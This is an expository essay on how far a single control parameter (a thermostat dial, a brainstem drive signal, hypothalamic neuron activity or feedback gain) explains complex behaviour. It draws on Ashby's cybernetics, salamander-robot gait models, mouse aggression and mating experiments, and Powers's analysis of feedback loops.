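# How far a simple control parameter can account for complex goal-directed behaviour

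## What a control parameter is and what it is asked to explain

A household thermostat has one switch, which turns the heating on and off, and one setting, the chosen temperature. Over a winter week, the hall stays close to 20 °C even though the weather changes, people leave doors open and the oven runs for an afternoon. Someone who saw only the temperature record might think a person had been controlling the heating all week. People say that the thermostat "tries" to keep the house warm. An observer who explains a system's behaviour by a goal in this way is making a goal attribution.

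The setting is an example of a control parameter, which is a quantity with few values, or with a single dimension, whose value selects or scales what a more complex system does. Everything it acts on is the controlled system, here the boiler, the radiators, the walls and the air. Room temperature, the quantity that stays nearly constant, is the regulated variable. An open door is a disturbance, an outside influence that would change the temperature if nothing opposed it. Biology has similar cases with much more complex behaviour. For example, a single signal to the brainstem can make a cat walk, trot or gallop. This raises the question of how much of the gallop the signal explains and how much is due to the spinal cord, the legs, the ground and the history that fitted them to one another.

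The subject began in physiology. Claude Bernard wrote in 1865 of the *milieu intérieur*, the body's internal environment, and Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" for its constancy in 1926, according to the medical reference work StatPearls. *From Claude Bernard to Walter Cannon. Emergence of the concept of homeostasis* (2008) traces the idea from Bernard through Henderson and Haldane to Cannon. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which treated purposeful action as action guided by feedback, and Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) gave the new study of control in animals and machines its name. The subject's vocabulary owes most to an English psychiatrist, W. Ross Ashby. His *Design for a Brain* (1952) set out to show how a mechanical system could behave adaptively, and *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) reworked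 the ideas for readers with only elementary mathematics. *Situating homeostasis in organisms* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) argues that the cyberneticists narrowed Bernard and Cannon's broad notion of regulation to negative feedback, in which a deviation causes an action that reduces it. The thermostat illustrates that narrower notion, but a simple parameter can also do other things.

### States, fields and parameters

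For Ashby, a system is a list of variables that an experimenter chooses and could in principle read from dials. The state of the system is the set of readings at one instant. If the list for a swinging pendulum contains only its angle, a reading of zero does not determine what happens next, because the bob may be moving left or right. If the list also includes angular velocity, the present state determines the next one, however the pendulum reached it. In 1952 Ashby called such a system "absolute". The chapter *The State-determined System*, from the second edition of his book (Ashby, 1960), uses the clearer name "state-determined".

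If the experimenter releases the system from every possible starting state and draws the path it follows from each, the resulting map is the system's field. Ashby suggests that readers new to the word substitute "typical way of behaving", which works well enough.

A parameter is a quantity that is not included among a system's variables. The pendulum's length is one. In Ashby's example, the two-variable system has one definite field with a 40 cm string and another with a 60 cm string. By ordinary mechanics, a bob that passes the lowest point at 147 degrees per second swings out to about 30 degrees on the short string and about 37 on the long one. In general, changing any parameter that affects the system changes its field, and if a state-determined system later has a new field, some parameter must have changed in between. Ashby (1947) had already reached the same idea through algebra. A quantity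 that stays constant can be absorbed into the equations for the other variables, and when it jumps to a new constant value, those variables have a new organisation.

A control parameter is a parameter that something actually varies, whether a hand, a nerve or another part of the machine. A system has endless parameters, including gravity, the viscosity of the air and the magnetic field in the room, but most of them stay constant.

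Ashby's 1956 book gives an even simpler example, a machine with four states and a switch with three positions. The entries in its table give the next state.

| Switch position | From *a* | From *b* | From *c* | From *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *c* | *d* | *d* | *b* |
| 2 | *b* | *a* | *d* | *c* |
| 3 | *d* | *c* | *d* | *b* |

If the machine starts in *a* with the switch at 1, it goes to *c* and then alternates between *d* and *b*. At 2 it alternates between *a* and *b*. At 3 it leaves *a* and cycles through *d*, *b* and *c*. Ashby insists that "change" means two things here. The machine moves from state to state by its own workings, while someone outside moves it from one way of behaving to another. The example also shows, on a small scale, what the dispute over simple controls is about, because the switch's three positions only select among behaviours that the table's twelve entries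 define.

Whether something is a parameter depends on what is on the system's list of variables. In a house without a thermostat, the indoor temperature falls towards the outdoor temperature when the heating is off and climbs towards some much higher level when it is on. The heating switch selects between these two fields, so it is a parameter of the house. When a thermostat is connected, the temperature operates the switch, so the switch becomes a variable and the dial setting is the parameter. *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (Di Paolo, 2006), a lecture on Ashby's theory, gives the general rule that two state-determined systems interact when the variables of one act on the parameters of the other. Ashby also allows the line between organism and environment to be drawn in different places. When a mechanic with an artificial arm repairs an engine, the arm may count as part of the man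 or as part of the machinery he is struggling with. This freedom causes no problem as long as anyone who says that a parameter controls some behaviour also says which variables are on the list.

### Three jobs for a simple parameter

One job of a control parameter is to start a pattern of behaviour or to select among several. Ashby treats the stimulus in a physiological experiment as such a parameter. A tap on a tendon changes the field for an instant and the leg's state moves away from rest, then returns when the old field is restored. A lasting change in a parameter can select between whole ways of responding. In an experiment he cites from Girden and Culler, a dog acquired a conditioned reflex under the paralysing drug curare, lost it when the drug wore off, and showed it again under a fresh dose. The presence or absence of the drug determined which response the dog gave, but nobody could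 work out what the response looked like from a description of the drug. When a dog learns to respond to an electric bell, the stimulus could be taken to be the hammer, the air, the eardrum or the acoustic nerve. Ashby points out that the experimenter directly controls only the contact switch, and that the rest belongs to the system the switch acts on.

A parameter can also set a target. Ashby prints a tracing from a thermostatically controlled bath, which shows the temperature following the control setting as somebody moved it up and down. Here the parameter and the outcome are both measured in degrees, whereas a tap on a tendon is not on the same scale as its outcome. A set point is a target value that is physically present in the controller and that the controller compares with the regulated variable. StatPearls credits James Hardy with bringing the idea into physiology. A system can return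 to one place without a set point, though. A pendulum pushed aside goes back towards the centre, although no part of it records where the centre is. According to Ashby, a medieval scientist would have said that it seeks the centre.

The remaining job is to signal that something is wrong and that the present arrangement has to change. Ashby's recurring example is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may sniff at the fire, stalk it or walk almost into it, but as an adult it sits where the heat is moderate. A burn is a crude signal because it shows that the last action was bad but not where the cat should sit. In Ashby's theory such signals come from the essential variables, quantities such as body temperature or blood pressure that must stay within limits for the animal to survive. When one of them leaves its limits, parameters inside the animal change, and so does its way of behaving.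 Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate that such a crude signal can be enough.

Di Paolo asks how an essential variable can go out of bounds without killing the animal, and in what sense the variable was essential if the animal survives. The objection is right about the definition, but the theory can be repaired if the variable triggers a change before it reaches the lethal limit. Inborn regulation already has such a margin. According to *Design for a Brain*, the adrenal glands respond when blood glucose falls to about 0.07 per cent, and the tissues begin to starve below about 0.06 per cent.

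The distinction between these jobs matters because each leaves different work to the controlled system. A signal that starts or selects behaviour needs a repertoire, a set of behaviours the system can already produce. A target needs a mechanism that pushes the regulated variable back towards it when the variable strays. An alarm needs other arrangements to try and a way to stop at a good one. A household thermostat does two of these jobs, since its switch starts and stops the boiler and its dial sets the target.

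### Two senses of "account for"

Someone turns a thermostat dial from 18 to 21 degrees, and an hour later the house is warmer. In one sense, turning the dial completely accounts for the change, because it was enough to warm the house given that the boiler had fuel, the pipes were sound and the windows were shut. Ashby makes the same proviso for the pendulum, whose state determines its future only if other things stay constant, such as the length of the string.

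In the other sense, to account for a behaviour is to explain why it has the form it has. The number on a thermostat's dial does little to explain why the boiler runs longer on cold nights, or why the temperature returns after a disturbance instead of drifting or running away. Ashby describes a gas thermostat in which a capsule swells with heat and moves a lever that works the gas tap. He counts six effects that its designer has to know, including whether the capsule expands or shrinks as it warms, which way the lever then moves, and whether more gas makes a larger flame. Even when five of the six are settled, stability still depends on how the last one fits them, and reversing a single component will probably make the whole system run away. If two such devices, one sound and one with a part reversed, are both pushed to 40 °C, they will behave differently even though both are set to 37. An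 engineer can state in advance the limits within which the sound one will stay, but can give no limits for the other except physical ones such as the melting point of its solder.

The stability also cannot be found by inspecting the parts one at a time. Ashby shows that joining two stable systems can produce an unstable whole, and joining two unstable ones can produce a stable whole. In this sense of "account for", then, much of the explanation has to come from how the parts fit together, and some from whatever fitted them together, whether a designer, natural selection or learning. Ashby separates the trigger of a behaviour from the origin of the ability in the case of shivering. Cold makes an animal start shivering, but the species' ability to shiver came from a much older process, and today's cold does not help explain it.

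The dial setting still explains why the house is at 21 rather than 18. The plumbing can't explain the difference, because it was the same at both temperatures. Many disagreements about simple controls come from confusing the question of why a system is in one state rather than another with the question of how it works.

### Busy actions and simple results

In a working regulator, the quantities that matter most are often the ones that hardly change. Ashby argues that in living things, keeping some variables constant may require vigorous activity in others. His best example is blood glucose. When it falls, adrenaline makes the liver release sugar, and appetite rises. When it climbs, insulin makes the liver take up sugar, muscle and skin remove more, and above about 0.18 per cent the kidneys excrete the excess. Together, these five activities keep blood glucose within a narrow range. The actions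 can be as elaborate as the surroundings require. Ashby notes that a thirsty fish need only swallow, while a thirsty antelope has to search, travel and find a safe way down to the river, though both must regulate the same variable, the water in their blood.

The danger in this approach is that the observer picks the variable that stays constant, and an ingenious observer can find such a variable behind almost anything. Ashby goes through a motor car part by part to show that the roof, springs, brakes and headlights all keep some bodily quantity within limits. He also raises the awkward case of whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes. He replies that the criterion is meant mainly for simpler creatures, though at least some of what people do may fall under it. This restriction means that a simple result has to be demonstrated case by case, by showing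 that the quantity would have moved further if the actions had not opposed the disturbance.

Two measures make the contrast between actions and results more exact. Variety, the subject of the second part of Ashby's 1956 book, is the number of distinguishable states something can take. An on-off switch has a variety of two, and the switch in the table above has a variety of three. Description length is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, such as a list of readings. The hall temperature is low on both measures, since "20, give or take half a degree" very nearly reproduces the record. The times at which the boiler fired take a long list to write down, because they follow the weather and the household's comings and goings. A fairly short program could work them out, but only if it were given the weather, the habits of the household and the physics of the house.

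A few short rules can also have long and varied consequences. Ashby's example is chess, whose few rules have not changed for a century although the games still differ, and he uses it to explain heredity. Using the figures he had in 1952, he argued that about 50,000 genes could not specify every connection among 10,000,000,000 neurons, so they had to fix a few general rules and leave the details to circumstance. A switch with two positions may likewise start a long and varied course of events. The length may come from the machine, its environment or the rules that connect them, and the number of switch positions does not show which.

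## A single drive signal that starts and selects behaviour

In a decerebrate cat, a cut through the brainstem stops commands from the forebrain from reaching the legs. Depending on where the cut is, the cat either only stands by reflex or also walks without prompting. In 1966 Shik, Severin and Orlovsky discovered a small part of the midbrain, which became known as the mesencephalic locomotor region, where electrical stimulation makes a decerebrate cat walk. This line of work showed that one signal can make such a cat walk, trot or gallop.

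Takakusaki, Chiba and colleagues (2015), in *Brainstem control of locomotion and muscle tone*, put a decerebrate cat on a treadmill and stimulated the region 50 times a second at increasing currents. At 10 microamperes the cat did not move. At 20 it stepped, with a cycle of about 1.0 second for each leg, and at 30 the cycle shortened to 0.82 seconds. The threshold for stepping was therefore between 10 and 20 microamperes, and above it a stronger current produced faster stepping. These recordings come from a single cat, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact currents. In another preparation, a cat that was already walking slowly, with a cycle of 1.0 to 1.1 seconds, began to gallop under stimulation, with a cycle of 0.5 to 0.6 seconds.

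The signal contains very little information. At 20 microamperes, the electrode delivered about 50 identical pulses in each step cycle, and none marked when to lift a paw or change from the left leg to the right. That timing came from networks of neurons in the spinal cord, called central pattern generators, which can produce a rhythm without rhythmic input. To study such a network alone, Takakusaki and colleagues immobilised a cat, so that no sensation from moving legs could reach the cord, and recorded from a neuron that serves a calf muscle. During steady stimulation of the midbrain, the neuron's voltage still rose and fell every 1.1 to 1.4 seconds.

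The current needed to start walking depends on activity elsewhere in the nervous system. In the treadmill cat, the 10 microamperes that had no effect alone produced walking when the researchers also stimulated a site in the medulla, lower in the brainstem, that raises muscle tone. Stronger stimulation of that site turned fast walking into a gallop. Stimulating another medullary site, which abolishes muscle tone, weakened the walking.

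A drug could also change the effect of stimulation. In one cat, the team tested 49 points in and around the region. Stimulating three points made the cat walk, and stimulating nine made its muscles go limp. The researchers then injected atropine, which blocks one type of receptor for the transmitter acetylcholine, into a neighbouring part of the brainstem and tested the same points with the same current. This time eight points produced walking and one produced limpness. The effect of the current at a given point therefore depended on the state of the brainstem.

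The electrode's position matters just as much. On one electrode track, with test points a millimetre apart, the same current of 30 microamperes stiffened the legs at the top point, produced walking at the next and stepping that soon faded at the one below, and abolished muscle tone at the lowest. Takakusaki and colleagues warn that current spreads to neighbouring cells and that it is hard to know which neurons an electrode has affected. The cat experiments therefore show that one graded signal can start walking and change the gait, but they reveal little about the mechanism.

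### A salamander robot that changes gait

Ijspeert, Crespi and colleagues (2007), in *From swimming to walking with a salamander robot*, built a system whose entire mechanism can be inspected. They chose the salamander because it has two very different gaits. On land it moves diagonally opposite legs together while its body bends in an S-shaped standing wave, with still points at the shoulders and hips. In water it folds its legs back and sends a travelling wave from head to tail. Weak stimulation of the midbrain region makes the salamander walk, and stronger stimulation makes it switch abruptly to swimming at some threshold. Within each gait, stronger stimulation raises the frequency of the movements.

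The robot is 85 cm long and has ten motors, six to bend the spine and four to turn the legs. Its controller is a simulated spinal cord with a double chain of 16 oscillators along the body and four more for the limbs. The controller receives two drive signals, one for the left side and one for the right. Unequal drives make the robot turn. When the drives are equal, the robot goes straight and the controller depends on a single number, *d*.

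Each oscillator *i* has a phase θᵢ, which is its position in the cycle, and an amplitude rᵢ. The phase follows the equation

dθᵢ/dt = 2πνᵢ + Σⱼ rⱼ wᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ − φᵢⱼ)

The first term is the oscillator's own pace, νᵢ cycles per second. The sum adds the influence of the oscillators connected to it. The weight wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from *j* to *i*, and φᵢⱼ is the phase difference that this connection favours. If *j* is slightly further ahead than that, the sine is positive and *i* speeds up; if *j* is not far enough ahead, *i* slows down. A second equation governs the amplitude:

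d²rᵢ/dt² = aᵢ[(aᵢ/4)(Rᵢ − rᵢ) − drᵢ/dt]

Here aᵢ is a positive constant, and the amplitude rᵢ settles smoothly at a value Rᵢ. The output is xᵢ = rᵢ(1 + cos θᵢ), which resembles a burst of nerve activity followed by a rest. The difference between the left and right outputs sets the target angle of each spinal motor, while the leg motors follow the phases of the limb oscillators.

The drive *d* affects the oscillators only through νᵢ and Rᵢ. Both rise linearly with *d* between a lower and an upper threshold, and the oscillator is silent outside that range. All the oscillators start at a drive of 1, but the limb oscillators stop at 3 and the body oscillators at 5.

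| Drive *d* | Limb oscillators | Body oscillators | Gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | silent | silent | none |
| 1 to 3 | active, 0.2 to 0.6 cycles per second | follow the limbs in a standing wave | walking |
| 3 to 5 | silent | active, 0.9 to 1.3 cycles per second, in a travelling wave | swimming |
| Above 5 | silent | silent | none |

A single limb oscillator connected to a single body oscillator shows why the body follows the limbs at low drive. The two can settle into a common rhythm only if the connection makes up for the difference between their natural frequencies, which requires r·w to be at least 2π times that difference. Close to the switch, the limb oscillator runs at 0.6 cycles per second and the body oscillator would run at 0.9 on its own, so r·w must be at least 2π × 0.3, or about 1.9. Ijspeert and colleagues made the limb-to-body connections stronger than those within the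 body chain, and the limbs hold the whole body to their slower rhythm.

When the drive passes 3, the limb oscillators saturate and their amplitude rⱼ falls to zero. They then stop influencing the body oscillators, because rⱼ multiplies the weight in the phase equation. The body chain's own connections tend to produce a travelling wave, so the robot stops stepping and starts to swim. The frequency jumps because the limb oscillators no longer slow the faster body oscillators.

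Real salamanders show a similar jump in frequency. *Pleurodeles waltl* walks at 0.6 to 1.2 cycles per second and swims at 1.6 to 2.9, with nothing in between. The robot is slower, partly because the team lowered the frequencies to suit its motors, and it swims at 0.08 to 0.14 body lengths per second, compared with 0.4 to 1.2 for the animal. Ijspeert and colleagues tested one of their assumptions on salamander tissue and confirmed that limb and body muscles receive different rhythms from the same drive when the limb and body oscillators are separated. They had less evidence that limb oscillators saturate first, which is the assumption that explains the switch from walking to swimming. Thirteen years later, a team that included Ijspeert still listed it as a hypothesis. The mechanism works in the robot, but salamanders may switch in some other way.

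Drives of 2.9 and 3.1 are nearly the same signal, but they produce different waves, speeds and uses of the legs. These differences come entirely from the thresholds and connections. If the limb oscillators had an upper threshold of 5 like the other oscillators, a rising drive would make the robot walk faster and faster and then stop, without ever swimming. The equations also don't represent water or dry ground, so whatever sets the drive has to match the gait to the surroundings.

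### How many signals a repertoire needs

One number can produce two gaits, but the same arrangement might fail for a larger repertoire. In *Reproducing Five Motor Behaviors in a Salamander Robot*, Knüsel, Crespi and colleagues (2020) studied five salamander behaviours: swimming, stepping forward on land, stepping backward on land, stepping along the bottom under water, and struggling when gripped by the hips. Their robot was 111 cm long, and its simulated cord had 50 oscillators for the trunk and tail and four for the limbs. They ran it as five "individuals" whose oscillators differed at random.

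They concluded that two independent drives are enough. For the four behaviours other than swimming, one drive went to the limbs and the other to the trunk and tail. Forward stepping on land took drives of about 0.60 and 1.00, and struggling took about 0.27 and 0.38. The two values control how fast different parts of the spinal cord would oscillate on their own. Because a faster part leads a slower one, the difference between the drives determines whether the wave of muscle activity travels towards the tail, travels towards the head or stands still.

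That count covers the rhythms in the spinal cord, but the movements also needed other changes. For backward stepping, Knüsel and colleagues reversed the rotation of the legs by hand and changed the timing between legs and body. Backward stepping and struggling both required muscles with ten times the gain. For walking under water they put 72 g of lead in the robot's head, and for struggling they taped the undersides of its feet so that they would slip. Real salamanders have a limp tail when they step under water. Reproducing this took a third drive, fixed at zero, and in simulation the limp tail cut drag by about 30 per cent. All of these are also parameters in Ashby's sense, so the count is two only if the list of variables stops at the spinal cord. Knüsel and colleagues themselves expect that more realistic limbs would need more drives.

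The number of drive signals needed can also fall. When the team gave every oscillator the same drive for swimming, each segment lagged behind the one in front by about 6.1 per cent of a cycle, which put too many bends in the body. They then added simulated stretch sensors that fed the bending of each joint back to the nearby oscillators. The lag fell to 1.9 per cent, the value in live salamanders, and a single drive was enough. On land the same feedback worked only with its sign reversed. Feedback from a suitable body in water can therefore have the same effect as a second command from the brain, and an observer could not tell from the swimming pattern alone which had produced it.

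Mammals may use separate signals for speed and gait. *Computational modeling of brainstem circuits controlling locomotor frequency and gait* (Ausborn, Shevtsova and colleagues, 2019) modelled two neighbouring centres in the mouse's locomotor region, the cuneiform nucleus and the pedunculopontine nucleus. As drive to the cuneiform nucleus increased, the simulated mouse went from walking to trotting, galloping and finally bounding, at up to 10 or 11 steps per second. Drive to the pedunculopontine nucleus produced only walking and trotting, at up to about 8 steps per second.

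In the wiring that Ausborn and colleagues propose, the pedunculopontine and cuneiform nuclei both feed a pathway that speeds up the spinal rhythm generators, one for each leg. Only the cuneiform nucleus also feeds a second pathway, which weakens the connections that keep the left and right legs alternating. Without that alternation, the legs move together, as they do in a gallop. When the modellers switched off the pedunculopontine nucleus and kept stimulating the cuneiform nucleus, speed rose more slowly but the second pathway was unaffected, so galloping began at a lower step rate. Step rate and gait usually change together, but in this model step rate alone does not determine gait.

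Ausborn and colleagues tuned the connection strengths to reproduce experiments on mice, so the match is weak support for the two pathways. They present the pathways as a proposal for others to test. The experiments also disagree. In one, activating the pedunculopontine nucleus produced slow walking, while in another it flexed the muscles of resting mice but was poor at getting them to walk.

Near each change of gait, the model has a range of drives at which either of two gaits is stable, and which one appears depends on whether the drive has been rising or falling. In the range between trotting and galloping, for example, telling which gait the animal is using requires knowing the drive's recent history as well as its present value.

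### A scale of aggression in the hypothalamus

Other signals select among whole social behaviours. In mice, the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, a patch less than a millimetre long, contains neurons that carry an oestrogen receptor and are named after its gene, *Esr1*. Researchers can make these neurons sensitive to light and activate them through an optical fibre. This method, called optogenetics, affects only the chosen type of cell, whereas an electrode also excites passing nerve fibres.

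*Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* (Falkner and Lin, 2014) reviews experiments in which researchers used light to activate Esr1 neurons in male mice. Weak light made a mouse mount another mouse, strong light made it attack, and intermediate light produced a mixture of the two. Activating neighbouring cells that lack the receptor did not increase attacks. Silencing the Esr1 neurons kept mice from starting an attack and stopped those already fighting. Mounting and attacking are innate, unlike the learned acts that hunger can also prompt. Brighter light seems to switch a mouse from one to the other, much as a stronger current turns a walk into a gallop.

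It is less clear that the cells work like a dial in ordinary life. Electrical recordings show activity in this area rising as a male goes from investigating another male to attacking him, but falling as he goes from investigating a female to mounting her. Falkner and Lin suggest that weak stimulation may resemble the brain's response to a female and strong stimulation its response to a male. In that case mounting and attack would not reflect low and high levels of the same signal. A single scale would be much more plausible if mounting males is a mild form of aggression used to establish dominance, as the later literature often treats it.

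Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, looked for such a scale in the cells' natural activity. They reanalysed recordings from miniature head-mounted microscopes, which show calcium signals in single neurons in moving mice. Few Esr1 neurons were active specifically during attack, which was puzzling because activating the population causes attack. They therefore fitted a statistical model to the activity of the whole population in six male mice. The model compressed the recordings into seven or eight dimensions. It also received the distance between the two animals and the angle at which they faced each other, as a proxy for what the mouse could sense. The team fitted the model without the record of sniffing, mounting and attack, then compared that record with the result.

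One dimension was far slower than the others, and it still appeared when the team left out the distance and the angle. Along any such dimension, activity *x* roughly follows dx/dt = −x/τ + input, so *x* decays as e^(−t/τ) once the input ends. With a time constant τ of 5 seconds, half the activity remains after about 3.5 seconds. The slow dimension had a time constant of over 100 seconds, so half remains after more than a minute, and recent provocations add up instead of fading away. This dimension forms an approximate line attractor. In a perfect line attractor, activity doesn't decay at all, and here the system stays almost wherever its input has left it along a line of states.

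The position on this line rose as the mouse became more aggressive. On a normalised scale it averaged 0.30 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while it mounted him and 0.82 while it attacked. A threshold on the scale separated attack from sniffing with an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 means neither misses nor false alarms, and from mounting with a score of 0.74. Single attacks lasted about 5 seconds, but the slow activity persisted through the pauses between them. In some recordings the experimenters removed the intruder and put in another male 30 to 60 seconds later. The newcomer caused a brief surge, after which the activity returned to nearly the same point on the line.

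Across 14 mice, those with a longer time constant spent more of their time attacking (r² = 0.77). Arousal that takes longer to wear off may make a mouse more aggressive, but fighting more often could equally well have changed the neurons.

The recordings do not establish whether the position on the line is a control parameter. The analysts calculated this position as a weighted sum of the neurons' activity and did not record it directly as a single signal. About a fifth of the neurons contributed substantially to the sum, which accounted for 19.5 per cent of the variation in the neurons' activity. A slow signal can match slowly escalating behaviour because it drives the behaviour or merely because it accompanies it, and it would be a control parameter only if it drove the behaviour.

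Nair and colleagues acknowledged this and described the experiments that would decide the matter. One would briefly activate the contributing neurons to test whether the population activity leaves the line and then returns to it. Another would selectively inactivate the slow neurons, which should abolish movement along the line and, if the line controls aggression, change how far a fight escalates. The optogenetic experiments on Esr1 neurons do not settle these questions, because the light activated the whole population together and may have produced patterns that never occur naturally.

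Which line appears also depends on the other animal in the cage. When Nair and colleagues fitted the model to encounters with females, they found another slow dimension, and activity along it rose as the male went from sniffing to mounting to copulation. The neurons behind it were mostly different from those behind the first line, with an overlap of about 8 per cent. They found no such line in the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus that promotes mating. Activity there changed quickly, and different cells became active in turn as the male moved from one act to the next.

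### The same signal in a different setting

Experiments on a drive signal usually vary the signal and keep everything else the same, which makes the signal look powerful. The opposite design keeps the signal the same and changes the animal or its surroundings. Formal measures can divide causal credit among the signal, the animal and the surroundings, but changing one at a time already shows much about what each contributes.

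Early researchers who stimulated the hypothalamus found that a single electrode tip could produce very different behaviours, depending on the strength, frequency and duration of the current and on the experimental surroundings. Many concluded that no fixed link exists between a place in the hypothalamus and a kind of behaviour. According to Falkner and Lin, this conclusion was too strong. Later systematic mapping with smaller electrodes showed that stimulating particular places does produce predictable behaviours, so some of the earlier variety probably came from large electrodes that excited several neighbouring systems at once. Even with the smaller electrodes, however, changing the strength of the current often produced more than one behaviour from the same place.

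The behaviour can also depend heavily on the animal's own biology. *Ventromedial Nucleus of the Hypothalamus Neurons Under the Magnifying Glass* describes an experiment in which researchers activated the oestrogen-receptor neurons in female mice of two laboratory strains. Swiss Webster females attacked, while C57BL/6 females showed sexual behaviour. The researchers targeted the same cell type in both strains, so the difference in behaviour must come from differences between the animals' brains.

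Modern versions of the experiment also show how much the target affects behaviour when experimenters do not vary the signal. When a male mouse is alone in his cage, light on the aggression area makes him move slightly more than usual but produces nothing like fighting. When another mouse is present, the same light makes him attack. If the opponent has his back to a wall, the attacker often breaks off, possibly because he cannot reach the place he prefers to bite. Rats under electrical stimulation leap at an opponent that stands upright, and they grapple when one of the pair loses balance after a leap.

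Stimulated rats and mice also attack targets they would normally leave alone, including anaesthetised animals, potential mates and even an inflated rubber glove. Falkner and Lin conclude that the stimulation may raise the animal's motivation to attack, while circuits further along produce the actual movements. The attacks on the glove support this reading over a fixed motor programme, because the mouse still has to find the glove and direct its bites at it.

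Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025), in *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, traced how a drive signal and an object combine to produce mounting. They used light to activate Esr1 neurons in the medial preoptic area of male mice. When alone, the stimulated males sang, as male mice do in courtship, but did not mount. When they had something to mount, they did so almost regardless of whether it was a female, another male, a ball or a toy mouse (eight mice, six trials each).

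The next experiments tested what males needed to sense before mounting an object. They still mounted in the dark, so they did not need sight. They also still mounted after their whiskers were cut off, but not when their faces were numbed as well (five mice, 20 trials each). If the stimulating light was on while a male approached an object but went off before he touched it, he did not mount. Salay and colleagues concluded that touching a solid object releases the behaviour, provided that the drive is present at that moment.

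The team then looked for where the brain combines drive and touch. A robotic arm brought an object up to the faces of 14 head-fixed mice while electrodes recorded from 2,300 neurons across nine brain regions. The mice could not mount in this position, so the team instead counted singing together with reaching out both forepaws, which is how a male begins to grasp a female. In a small thalamic region, the parvocellular subparafascicular nucleus, about 40 per cent of the neurons fired more to drive and touch together than to either alone, compared with roughly 5 to 15 per cent in the other regions.

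When the two inputs came together, about 70 per cent of those thalamic cells fired faster than the sum of their responses to each input alone, compared with about 12 per cent of cells in the other eight regions. This happens because the preoptic neurons are inhibitory and mostly connect to inhibitory cells in the thalamic region, which otherwise restrain the cells that respond to touch. The drive silences the restraining cells, so a touch has a much larger effect. Salay and colleagues also report that a group of neurons in the region, identified by a hormone called parathyroid hormone 2, was essential for mounting and could promote it.

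The roles of the light, the ball and the brain circuits in the ball experiment are fairly clear. The light made the male ready to mate, and without it he would have ignored the ball. The ball's touch determined when and where he tried to mate. The thalamic circuit made the attempt depend on both the light and the touch, and other circuits produced the grasping and mounting, which resemble neither the light nor the ball.

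A male mouse does not normally court a ball, however. The thalamic cells cannot be what prevents him, because without stimulation they responded similarly to the touch of an anaesthetised female, an anaesthetised male and an inanimate object. The selectivity most likely comes from the drive, which normally rises in response to the smell, sound and behaviour of a possible mate. By turning the drive on with light, the experimenters bypassed whatever had made it depend on the right partner. The artificial signal is therefore simpler than the natural one. Both may consist of more or less activity in the same cells, but the natural level already reflects what the animal has sensed about the other mouse.

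## Feedback loops with one threshold or one target

In a feedback loop, the result of an action changes the signal that produces the action, so one fixed target can lead to a long and varied series of actions. Light from an optical fibre, by contrast, keeps a mouse's neurons active whatever the mouse does next.

### The algebra of a single loop

Let *d* be the temperature that a room would have with the heating off, so that *d* stands for the disturbance. The heater adds *o* degrees, and the temperature of the room is

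y = o + d

The controller subtracts *y* from a target *r* and sets the heater in proportion to the difference:

o = G(r − y)

The gain *G* is the number of degrees of heating that each degree of error produces. Solving the two equations together gives the steady state:

y = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)

o = G(r − d)/(1 + G)

Suppose that the target *r* is 20 degrees and the gain *G* is 99. On a mild day, when the disturbance *d* is 10, the room is at 19.9 degrees and the heater adds 9.9. On a cold day, when *d* is −10, the room is at 19.7 degrees and the heater adds 29.7. Between the two days, the disturbance changes by 20 degrees, the heating by 19.8 and the room temperature by only 0.2. The room never quite reaches its target, because this heater gives no heat when the error is zero.

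With these numbers o = 0.99(20 − d), so over a month the heater's output varies almost as much as the weather, in the opposite direction. A simple controller can therefore produce a complicated record of actions by responding to complicated changes in its surroundings.

An on-off thermostat does much the same with a threshold instead of a gain. Suppose it turns the boiler on below 20 degrees and off above, and the boiler would add 40 degrees if it ran continuously. The boiler then has to run a quarter of the time when *d* is 10 and three quarters of the time when *d* is −10, so its firing times depend on the weather.

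A feedback controller can counteract disturbances without measuring them. In *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, Cziko gives the example of a car's cruise control, which senses only speed but still compensates for hills, headwinds, a heavy trailer and a fouled spark plug.

A feedback loop can keep a variable near its target only if its engine or heater is strong enough. If the heater in the example can add at most 25 degrees, the room falls to 15 when *d* is −10, however high the gain. High gain also makes timing critical. Suppose the controller reads the temperature and resets the heater completely at each step. When *d* drops from 10 to −10, the room briefly stands at −0.1 degrees, the controller sets the heater to add 1,990, and each later correction is larger than the last. The engineer William Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, calculated that such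 a loop settles only if the heater moves less than a fraction 2/(1 + G) of the way to its new setting at each step, which is 2 per cent here. At 1 per cent the heater goes straight to its final setting, which adds 29.7 degrees.

### What the actions reveal about the controller

Powers used this algebra to warn psychologists about a mistake he called the behavioural illusion. Let each unit of action *o* change the result *y* by *h*, so that y = ho + d. When the gain *G* is high, the action is close to (r − d)/h, which does not depend on *G*. The table gives the exact values for the heated room.

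| Loop | *y* at *d* = 10 | *y* at *d* = −10 | *o* at *d* = 10 | *o* at *d* = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G = 99, h = 1 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 9.9 | 29.7 |
| Gain doubled to 198 | 19.95 | 19.85 | 9.95 | 29.85 |
| Heater half as effective, h = 0.5 | 19.8 | 19.4 | 19.6 | 58.8 |

Doubling the gain hardly changes how the action depends on the disturbance, but halving the heater's effect nearly doubles the action. An experimenter who varies *d* and records *o* therefore mostly measures the properties of the heater and the room.

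Powers's example is a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head and which turns its head to follow a bug. The head matches the bug's movement precisely because of geometry, since a degree of head turning shifts the image on the retina exactly as far as a degree of bug movement. This precision does not require a finely calibrated chain from retina to neck muscles. When the head follows well, the image barely moves on the retina, so it cannot supply a precise measure of how far the bug has gone. The bird's nerves may be erratic and nonlinear, provided that the gain stays high.

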